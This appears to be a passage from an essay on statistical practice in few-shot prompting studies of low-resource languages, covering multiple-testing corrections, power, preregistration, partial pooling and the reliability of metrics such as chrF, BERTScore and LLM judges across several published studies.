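With Holm, the gains in Tamil, Swahili and Hindi are significant. With Benjamini–Hochberg, Thai is too.

The Holm procedure keeps the chance of making even one false claim in the family at 5% or less, however the tests are correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false claims among the claims made. If a study reports 40 gains using this method at a 5% rate, up to about two of them can be expected to be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for the usual kinds of positive correlation, but not for every pattern of correlation.

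The difference grows with the size of the family. Of the 15 p-values in the invented study, nine are below 0.05 without correction. If the researcher treats all 15 as one family, six are significant with Benjamini–Hochberg and only one with Holm. Swahili's p-value of 0.004 on chrF is significant with Holm in a family of five but not in a family of 15, so researchers need to define the family before they see the results.

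Holm's correction reduces power. For the full grid of 45 tests, its first limit is 0.05/45 = 0.0011, which requires an observed gain of 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. A true gain that a single test would detect 80% of the time has about a 32% chance of passing that limit. Restoring the 80% chance takes 2.1 times as many test items. Holm's later limits are looser, so the loss of power is smaller if several of the gains are large.

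Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad survey meant to find promising languages for further work, where a few mistakes do little harm. Holm is better if someone will act on each result, for example by changing the prompt in every language marked significant.

### Eighteen comparisons in Bashkir

Few studies of demonstrations correct for multiple tests. One that does is *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026), which had three models sort articles in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, into news and analysis. This is classification, so the results are only weak evidence about generated text, but the statistical problem is the same. The instruction was in Bashkir, Russian or English, and the prompt contained zero, four or eight demonstrations. Three models, three instruction languages and two demonstration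 counts (four and eight) give 18 comparisons with zero-shot, each on 100 articles.

| Model | Average gain in accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −0.015 | −0.080 to +0.060 |
| Phi-3-mini | +0.047 | −0.040 to +0.170 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | −0.030 | −0.090 to +0.050 |

Over all 18 comparisons, the average gain was 0.001. Two p-values were below 0.05 before correction, both for Phi-3-mini with English instructions. Four demonstrations raised its accuracy by 0.130 (p = 0.014) and eight raised it by 0.170 (p = 0.016). After Holm's correction, the p-values are 0.252 and 0.272, so neither gain is significant. Neither is significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure either. If no effect existed and the tests were independent, two or more of the 18 p-values would fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

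Phi-3-mini's gain could still be real. Without demonstrations it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, so the demonstrations may have clarified what the two labels meant.

With 100 articles, the study could reliably detect only very large gains. The median width of its 95% intervals is about 0.23, which implies a standard error of about 0.06 for a typical comparison. By the usual power formula, such a comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 17 percentage points before correction for multiple testing. To have the same chance of passing Holm's first threshold for 18 tests, the true gain would have to be about 23 points. Using all 1,701 articles in the test set would have reduced these detectable gains to about 4 and 6 points.

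Arabov and Khaybullina take the mixture of gains and losses as a sign that few-shot prompting is unstable, but the small sample could produce nearly all of the variation. The 18 gains and losses have a standard deviation of 0.071, and the widths of the intervals imply that chance alone would produce one of about 0.065.

They also tried prompts with one demonstration but left them out of the main analysis because the results varied so much. Including them raises the number of comparisons to correct for from 18 to 27. This makes no difference here because nothing was significant. In a study with positive results, dropping a condition after seeing its scores would make the correction too lenient.

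### A typical grid without tests

*OasisSimp* (2026) presents a dataset for sentence simplification, the task of rewriting complicated sentences in plainer language. Liu, Tian and colleagues tested eight models in English, Sinhala, Tamil, Thai and Pashto with zero, one and five demonstrations, and scored the outputs with SARI and BERTScore. Comparing each few-shot score with its zero-shot score gives 160 comparisons (8 models × 5 languages × 2 few-shot settings × 2 metrics). BLEU scores in the appendix add another 80.

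The paper reports "clear and consistent improvements" across all languages and models but contains no significance tests or confidence intervals. In its tables, 126 of the 160 scores rose, 33 fell and one stayed the same. In Sinhala, 17 rose and 14 fell. The largest fall was in EuroLLM's BERTScore in Sinhala, from 47.6 without demonstrations to −60.5 with five.

With five demonstrations, 36 of the 40 combinations of model and language improved on at least one of the two metrics, but only 26 improved on both. Gemma was the only model that improved on both metrics in all five languages.

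Many of the gains would probably remain significant after a correction for multiple testing. The English test set has about 2,000 sentences. If the change in SARI varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, the standard error would be 0.22. A true gain of 1 point would then have about an 80% chance of passing Holm's first threshold for 160 tests. In English, 12 of the 16 changes in SARI were gains of more than 1 point. The comparison also slightly favours zero-shot prompting, because Liu and colleagues tested nine temperatures without demonstrations and used the best one for each model in the few-shot prompts too.

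Significance tests would not show how to interpret disagreements between metrics. For Cmd-R in Pashto, five demonstrations raised BERTScore from 61.9 to 70.5 but lowered SARI from 34.4 to 31.0. SARI's score for keeping the right words rose, but its score for deleting the right words fell from 51.7 to 35.6, apparently because the model copied more of the original sentence. Copying can bring the output closer to the references, which share much of the original's wording, but it is poor simplification. Both changes could easily be significant, and the researcher would still have to decide which one matters.

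Fisher's version of the partial-conjunction test would be unsafe for counting languages in this dataset. The Tamil sentences are translations of some of the Sinhala ones, so the data for the two languages aren't independent.

### 150 tests corrected together

*Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes, 2026) shows that testing a whole grid is practical. The study tested translation into English from Beja, Chintang, Chukchi, Coptic and Xibe. It compared five prompts: a plain one, one with dictionary entries, and three that added grammatical analyses of the sentence to those entries, in one of two formats or in both. It didn't test demonstrations. Five prompts make ten pairs, and three models and five languages make 15 combinations, so there were 150 comparisons.

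For each comparison, they ran a paired t-test on the BERTScores of individual sentences, and they applied Holm's procedure to all 150 p-values together. Repeating the analysis with the Wilcoxon test gave the same decision in 145 cases. They had named BERTScore as the primary metric and BLEU and chrF++ as secondary.

After the correction, adding both formats of grammatical analysis to the dictionary entries still improved the score significantly in 14 of the 15 combinations. Adding the other format to a prompt that already contained the better one made no significant difference in any combination. A few-shot study could use the same design, with five prompts containing zero, one, three, five and eight demonstrations.

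The paper claims more than its tests support. It states that, for every language and model, at least one prompt with grammatical information significantly beat the dictionary alone. The table of tests shows an exception, GPT-5.6 Terra translating from Coptic, where the gains were at most 0.16 points on a 100-point scale. The paper also extends the claim to analyses produced automatically by a parser, but the differences in the table match the scores for analyses made by hand, so the correction applied to the 150 tests does not appear to cover the parser's analyses.

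### Naming the comparison in advance

Drug trials have the same problem, because one trial may measure many outcomes. In its guidance, the FDA, the US drug regulator, asks researchers to set out the important outcomes in an analysis plan before the trial. Exploratory outcomes need no correction, because researchers generally don't use them to support definite conclusions.

In preregistration, a researcher publishes a dated plan before collecting the data. For a few-shot study, the plan would name the models, languages, templates and shot counts, the rule for drawing demonstrations, the statistical test and one primary metric. Readers can then see which comparisons the researcher planned and which ones the researcher singled out afterwards.

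A plan also reduces the number of additional test items that the correction requires. The table shows how many test items a study needs for 80% power at Holm's strictest limit, relative to a study with a single test.

| Planned comparisons | Tests | Strictest limit | Relative number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric, one language, one shot count | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| One metric, five languages, one shot count | 5 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
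| Three metrics, five languages, three shot counts | 45 | 0.0011 | 2.1 |

The researcher can still report the other 40 comparisons in the large grid, labelled as exploratory.

A primary metric named in advance may still be the wrong one. In the air traffic control study, a researcher who had named ROUGE-L would have reported a significant gain, and one who had named the judge's overall rating would have reported none. Both reports would have been honest, but only one could have been right about the quality of the replies. Thronson and colleagues chose BERTScore because it had agreed well with human ratings elsewhere, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated it for languages like the ones they studied.

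LLM judges' ratings would have been a reasonable primary metric to register for the Bashkir study, but they ranked two of its models in the wrong order. Arabov and Khaybullina also had models write Bashkir text, which three LLM judges and three native speakers rated from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the judges' and the native speakers' ratings was 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16 for whether the text was correct Bashkir. On the second criterion, the judges rated GPT-2, a small model from 2019, slightly above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B (2.66 to 2.56), while the native speakers rated it well below (2.33 to 3.82).

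One remedy is to check the candidate metrics against human ratings in a small pilot before registering the plan. Another is to name two metrics with different weaknesses, such as chrF and ratings by native speakers, and claim an improvement only if both rise significantly. This second approach needs no correction for multiple testing, but it needs more test items.

A researcher can also register the order in which to test the metrics, then test each at 0.05 and stop at the first result that isn't significant. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false claim is possible only if the first metric with no real gain passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The drawback is that an early failure leaves the later metrics untested, however large their gains.

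Preregistration is also harder to trust in this field than in medicine, where a drug trial has no results until patients have taken the drug. A few-shot experiment on a public test set may take an afternoon, so a researcher could run it first and then register the plan that worked. A plan would be more convincing if it used sentences that nobody has yet collected or translated, or if someone else held the test set and did the final run.

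## How the effect differs between languages

The strongest evidence for demonstrations comes from translation involving low-resource languages. *Can Uniform Meaning Representation Help GPT-4 Translate from Indigenous Languages?* (Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on translation into English from Arápaho and Navajo, spoken in the United States, and Kukama, spoken in the Amazon. The five-shot prompt contained the five sentences most similar to the test sentence, with their translations. These are the average chrF scores.

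| Language | Test sentences | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arápaho | 406 | 13.0 | 32.9 |
| Kukama | 105 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| Navajo | 506 | 15.4 | 24.6 |

Wein's six paired t-tests on chrF and BERTScore all gave p-values below 0.0001, so the results would stay significant after correcting for six tests. The tests treat sentences as independent, although sentences from the same text are not. Still, most of these gains are large enough to remain significant even with much larger standard errors.

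It is less clear whether the gains would hold for a new text. The similar sentences used as examples came from the same collection as the test sentence, and apparently nothing prevented them from coming from the same text. Kukama gained the most although there were only 104 other sentences to choose from, which suggests that some of them were very close to the test sentence.

Better scores also didn't always mean correct translations. For an Arápaho sentence meaning "Wohei another story, I'm going to tell you another story", GPT-4 zero-shot produced a sentence about saying hello to a shopkeeper. With five demonstrations, it wrote "Wohei, then go ask him, the storyteller", which is closer in topic and has the right opening word but still has the wrong meaning.

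### Four demonstrations or eight

In *A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol*, Parshakov (2026) collected 457 sentences from 74 stories in Komi-Yazva, an endangered language of the Perm region in Russia, and had ten models translate them into Russian. The demonstrations were again similar sentences, but they always came from other stories to guard against overlap between texts. The table gives averages over the ten models.

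| Demonstrations | BLEU | chrF | TER (lower is better) | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 19.7 | 97.7 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 31.6 | 85.1 | 2.23 |
| 8 | 13.2 | 33.0 | 96.1 | 2.34 |

The first four demonstrations produced about 90% of the total gain in chrF and 95% of the gain in BLEU. The table has no confidence intervals, so the small improvements from four to eight demonstrations could be noise.

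Average TER worsened by 11 points between four and eight demonstrations. Parshakov suggests that the outputs needed more local edits, but a few very long outputs could have the same effect. TER has no upper limit, and the Russian sentences average only six words, so six surplus words add about 100 points to a typical sentence's score. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 156 over the three conditions, while the other nine models averaged between 59 and 101. A 110-point rise in DeepSeek's TER alone would account for the whole change in the average.

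### Ten languages and up to 1,000 demonstrations

The many-shot study by Lu and colleagues shows how much the gain varies when the model, template and test sentences stay the same. The table gives chrF++ scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash translating from English. The retrieved examples are those BM25 ranked most similar to the English test sentence.

| Language | Zero-shot score | Gain, 5 random | Gain, 5 retrieved | Gain, 1,000 random |
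|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamazight | 2.6 | +26.1 | +29.4 | +35.6 |
| Oro | 13.6 | +9.7 | +15.0 | +29.3 |
| Anaang | 15.9 | +7.0 | +9.9 | +13.1 |
| Ibibio | 25.0 | +1.4 | +3.7 | +9.6 |
| Emakhuwa | 26.8 | +1.4 | +4.1 | +9.2 |
| Efik | 31.3 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| Quechua | 33.4 | +1.1 | +2.5 | +5.4 |
| Ladin | 38.9 | +6.2 | +8.7 | +15.0 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 43.9 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +3.7 |
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | +2.9 | +3.2 | +5.4 |

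In half of these languages, five retrieved examples gave more than twice the gain of five random ones. The advantage of retrieval averaged 2.4 points with five examples and 2.7 with 50, but only 0.1 with 1,000. It was bound to shrink at 1,000 because the pool contained only 1,012 sentences, so the random and retrieved sets were nearly the same. With a larger pool, retrieval might still have helped.

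GPT-4.1's results were less uniform. One random demonstration lowered its score on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, in Efik, Anaang and Sudanese Arabic. These losses were 0.4 to 0.9 points and may be noise. On chrF++, only Sudanese Arabic got worse, by 0.3 points. With 1,000 demonstrations, spBLEU rose in all nine languages with a result, by 2.4 points in Anaang and up to 20.3 in Ladin. Tamazight has no result because the prompt exceeded the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

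The gain also depends on the direction of translation. With 1,000 demonstrations, Gemini gained an average of 13.0 points when translating from English and 4.2 when translating into English. A model that can already write English can benefit from the demonstrations only in interpreting the source text. Brown and colleagues found larger gains into English for GPT-3, but they changed the template along with the number of demonstrations.

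### When the same method helps one language and hurts another

Nearly all the changes in the studies so far were gains, but *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports both gains and losses. The study used two sizes of Llama 3.1 to translate 1,012 English sentences into five languages, with the same four human-translated examples for every sentence. The scores come from COMET, or for Zulu and Swahili from AfriCOMET, a version for African languages.

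| Language | 8B, zero-shot | 8B, four examples | 70B, zero-shot | 70B, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 72.1 | 75.9 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| Khmer | 62.0 | 65.0 | 72.7 | 51.1 |
| Pashto | 53.9 | 57.9 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Zulu | 23.3 | 24.7 | 37.8 | 38.9 |
| Swahili | 60.6 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 71.6 |

The smaller model improved in all five languages. The larger one improved in two, got slightly worse in two and lost 21.6 points in Khmer. Lee and colleagues repeated the Khmer test with ten sets of examples, using 100 sentences for each. Every set lowered the score, so an unlucky set can't explain the loss.

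The Khmer output was in the right language but far too long, averaging 439 tokens instead of 242. The model sometimes wrote the same strings for different sentences. Trimming the output wouldn't fix that, though it could recover some of the loss if the extra text followed a good translation. When the model first wrote its own examples resembling the test sentence, the problem disappeared and the score was 72.4, about the same as zero-shot. Lee and colleagues suspect that the fixed examples had too little to do with the sentences, but they leave the cause open.

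Results for Maltese show a similar split between models. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) tested 55 open models on classification and text generation (translation, summaries, headlines and turning data into sentences). One demonstration raised the average score on the generation tasks but made almost no difference to summaries of EU legal documents, where long inputs had to be cut short.

That average leaves out mT0 and BLOOMZ, two model families that make up nine of the 55 models, because demonstrations made them worse, as Zhang and colleagues had also found. The largest mT0 was the second-best model for generating Maltese without demonstrations. Someone who picked a model on that basis could therefore easily choose one that performs worse with demonstrations.

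### Output in the wrong language

The effect varies partly because models sometimes answer in the wrong language or script, which one or two demonstrations can often correct. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from English into Konkani, spoken in western India, and Tunisian Arabic, using the models Tower and Hermes, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

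Without demonstrations, Hermes scored 1.3 chrF++ in Konkani and Tower 0.7. With the best number of demonstrations, they scored 29.6 and 21.3. Ramasethu and colleagues report that the zero-shot output often drifted towards Marathi or Hindi, which are better represented in training data. This drift can't fully explain such low scores. Marathi and Hindi share a script and many words with the Konkani references, so output in either language should score well above 1. Many outputs were probably in another script, and naming the script in the instruction might have corrected some of them.

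In Tunisian Arabic, the zero-shot scores were already 24.3 for Hermes and 17.6 for Tower. Demonstrations raised Tower's score to 20.7 at best and lowered Hermes's, although one demonstration raised Hermes's BLEU from 4.6 to 6.3. These differences are small, and the researchers used the same 100 test sentences to choose the best number of demonstrations. They tested significance only for the effect of adding a translation into a related language.

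One demonstration isn't always enough for a model to write in the right language. Lu and colleagues show Gemini's attempts to translate one sentence into Oro, a small language of southern Nigeria. They say the output with one demonstration imitates Oro spelling, but it appears to be Igbo, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers. With ten demonstrations, the output no longer looks like Igbo.

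For Komi-Yazva, wrong-language output explains very little of the gain from demonstrations. Parshakov used a program to reject outputs that weren't in Russian, copied the source or contained extra commentary. An average of 443 of the 457 outputs passed without demonstrations, and 454 passed with four. Fixing about ten sentences, or 2% of the total, can't raise the average chrF by 12 points, so most of the gain must come from better translations.

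### Vocabulary

As in the Manchu study, retrieved examples probably beat random ones because similar sentences supply words that the model doesn't know. In Oro, 50 retrieved examples scored 7.2 points higher than 50 random ones. In Sudanese Arabic, which shares much of its vocabulary with standard Arabic, the difference was 0.5 points.

Lu and colleagues also replaced the Wikipedia-style examples with Bible verses, which are in the right language but often use words that don't suit the domain. The effect depended heavily on the language. With 1,000 verses, Efik scored 35.4 chrF++, almost as high as with Wikipedia-style examples (35.9), while Oro scored 25.3, compared with 43.2 with Wikipedia-style examples. Quechua scored 32.5, below its zero-shot score of 33.4, although 1,000 Wikipedia-style examples had raised it to 38.8.

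Adding a dictionary to 25 retrieved examples changed the scores for Efik and Anaang by −0.4 to +0.6 points. The examples may already have contained the most useful words, but the researchers also note that the available dictionaries are small and contain errors.

Demonstrations also take up more space in some languages, because models split rare scripts and unfamiliar words into many tokens. Ramasethu and colleagues counted 7.7 tokens per Konkani word for Tower, compared with 1.6 per English word. Tower can handle about 4,000 tokens, and its BLEU in Konkani fell to zero with more than three demonstrations. The researchers suspect that the prompts were getting too long, though Hermes, which has a larger window, also got worse beyond a few demonstrations.

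### Do languages with low scores gain more?

Languages with low zero-shot scores have more room to improve, and in Lu and colleagues' Gemini results they tended to gain more from 1,000 demonstrations. The correlation between zero-shot score and gain is −0.78, but much of this comes from Tamazight and Oro. Among the other eight languages the correlation is −0.47, and chance would produce one at least that strong about a quarter of the time.

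Ladin is the clearest exception, with the third-highest zero-shot score and the third-largest gain. Ladin has several written varieties, so the demonstrations may have shown the model which one the references use.

Such correlations need care, because noise alone makes them negative. Suppose a language's true zero-shot score is T, and that demonstrations add the same gain g in every language. The measured scores contain random errors, e for the zero-shot score and f for the few-shot score:

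zero-shot score = T + e

few-shot score = T + g + f

measured gain = g + f − e

The error e raises the zero-shot score and lowers the gain by the same amount. If the errors are independent of each other and of T, a line fitted to the gains has this slope:

slope = −Var(e) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

For example, suppose a study tests 100 items per language and accuracy is around 50%, so the standard error of each score is 5 points. If the true scores vary between languages with a standard deviation of 5 points, the slope is −25 / (25 + 25) = −0.5. A language that scores 10 points below average would seem to gain 5 points more than average, even if the demonstrations help every language equally.

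This hardly affects Lu and colleagues' data, where the zero-shot scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points between languages and each score rests on 997 sentences. It could easily produce the whole pattern in a study with small test sets and languages with similar zero-shot scores. A researcher can avoid the problem by taking the zero-shot score from one half of the test items and the gain from the other, so that the errors in the two are independent. They can also replace the zero-shot score with a separate measure, such as the number of Wikipedia articles in each language.

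### Testing whether two languages differ

An average over languages can describe none of them. For the larger Llama model, the five changes average −4.6, although four of the languages changed by less than 2 points. Without Khmer the average is −0.3, which looks like no effect but combines two gains of about 1 point with two losses of 1 to 2 points. (Both averages also mix two metrics.)

As with metrics, testing two languages separately doesn't show whether the effect differs between them. That requires testing the interaction between language and prompt, which is the difference between the two languages' gains from few-shot prompting.

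For two languages, this is simple. In the larger model, Nepali gained 0.8 points and Pashto lost 1.8, a difference of 2.6. If the paired differences have the same standard deviation in both languages and are independent, the standard error is:

SE = SD(d) × √(1/1,012 + 1/1,012) = 0.044 × SD(d)

The difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is true as long as SD(d) is below about 30 points. The paper doesn't report SD(d), but 30 points would be very large for COMET. Both languages have translations of the same English sentences, so the test could be made more precise by subtracting the Pashto gain from the Nepali gain for each sentence and testing the average of those differences.

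So these examples probably did have different effects in Nepali and Pashto. But the comparison used only one set of examples in each language, and other sets might not show the same difference. If gains varied between sets with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in the invented example about headlines, the difference between two languages would have a standard error of at least √(1.3² + 1.3²) = 1.8 points, so a difference of 2.6 points would not be significant. To claim that the languages themselves differ, a researcher needs several sets of examples in each.

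The datasets also have to be comparable. In Wein, the gain was 17.6 chrF points larger for Kukama than for Navajo, far too much to be noise. But the two collections contain different texts, and the Kukama collection may have had more near-duplicates. The test would show a difference between two datasets without showing that demonstrations work better for Kukama.

With more than two languages, a single test can check whether all the gains are equal. The researcher first calculates an average gain in which precise results count for more, weighting each language by 1/SE². The test statistic adds up how far each language lies from that average:

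Q = Σ (gain − average gain)² / SE²

If the true gains are equal and the estimates are independent, Q will usually be close to the number of languages minus one. In the invented study below, SD(d) is 10 points in every language, but the test sets differ in size.

| Language | Test items | Measured gain | SE | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | +3.0 | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| B | 400 | +1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
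| C | 400 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| D | 100 | +4.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| E | 25 | −3.1 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

The weighted average gain is 1.3 and Q is 40. If the true gain were the same in all five languages, Q would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time, so the gains clearly differ. Language E looks the worst by far, but it contributes little to Q because its test set is small.

### Partial pooling

Once a researcher knows that the gains differ, the next problem is to estimate each one. Taking every measured gain at face value makes languages with small test sets look extreme, like D and E in the invented study. Using the overall average for every language would hide real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each estimate towards the average, and moves imprecise estimates further:

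pooled gain = average + w × (measured gain − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gains between languages. A mixed-effects model with language as a random effect estimates τ and does this calculation automatically. In the invented study, τ is about 2 points.

| Language | Measured gain | w | Pooled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | 0.94 | +2.9 |
| B | +1.0 | 0.94 | +1.0 |
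| C | −0.5 | 0.94 | −0.4 |
| D | +4.5 | 0.80 | +3.9 |
| E | −3.1 | 0.50 | −0.9 |

The estimates for the three languages with 400 items barely change. The estimate for Language E moves halfway to the average, and its standard error falls from 2.0 to about 1.4. Demonstrations may still do harm in Language E, but 25 sentences are weak evidence for a loss of 3 points when the other languages gained 1.4 on average.

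The method assumes that the languages are similar enough for each one's result to help estimate the others, and that their true gains roughly follow a bell curve. Khmer breaks that assumption. For the larger Llama model, the standard deviation of the measured gains is 1.5 points without Khmer and 9.6 with it. Including Khmer would make τ so large that the other estimates would hardly be pooled, and would move Khmer's loss towards an average unrelated to its cause. A researcher who finds such a result should look at the outputs and report that language separately.

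Five languages also give only a rough estimate of τ. With more languages, the statistical model can include known differences between them, such as the script or whether developers trained the language model on the language. Each language's estimate then moves towards the average for similar languages.

### Scores that mean different things in different languages

These scores are not equally trustworthy in every language. Lu and colleagues had no trained metric such as COMET for the ten languages they studied, so they measured overlap with a single reference translation. They also asked a native speaker of Oro to rate Gemini's translations of one sentence from 0 to 100. The rating was 0 with up to ten demonstrations and 60 with 250. But over the whole test set, the overlap score (chrF++) for Oro had already risen from 13.6 to 24.8 with the first ten random demonstrations.

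This example shows that a large gain in chrF++ can begin before the translations are useful. When a model starts writing Oro-like words, its output shares more characters with the reference, even if the sentence makes no sense. One sentence can't show how often this happens, though the researchers noticed a similar pattern in Ibibio.

Overlap scores can also be too low. Ramasethu and colleagues found Konkani translations that were plausible and related in meaning to the reference but scored very low because the wording differed. Such low scores are more likely in a language with many word forms or no settled spelling. A higher score in such a language may partly reflect the model learning the reference translator's spelling.

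BERTScore has a different weakness, which is that bad translations can get scores that look high. In Wein's study, the zero-shot translations averaged 0.86 to 0.87 in all three languages, although the printed samples had almost nothing to do with the source. Five demonstrations raised the averages to between 0.88 and 0.90.

Scores often can't be compared between languages. Lee and colleagues' zero-shot scores for the larger model are 37.8 in Zulu and 79.8 in Nepali, but they come from different metrics, so they don't show that the Nepali translations were twice as good. Even with one metric, a gain of 2 points may matter more to readers in one language than in another, so it is safer to compare whether scores rose or fell than by how much.

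LLM judges are probably most reliable when the output is in a language they know well. Parshakov's judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated Russian text, and its ranking of the models largely agreed with the overlap metrics. Other GPT models ranked them in nearly the same order, though judges from one developer may miss the same errors. In the Bashkir study, the judges rated text in the low-resource language itself, and their ratings of whether it was correct Bashkir barely agreed with those of native speakers.

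A multilingual study therefore needs some human ratings in each language, especially where automatic scores improve most. If native speakers rated even 50 pairs of outputs per language, without knowing which prompt produced which, their ratings would reveal a case like Oro, where the score rises but the translations remain unusable.
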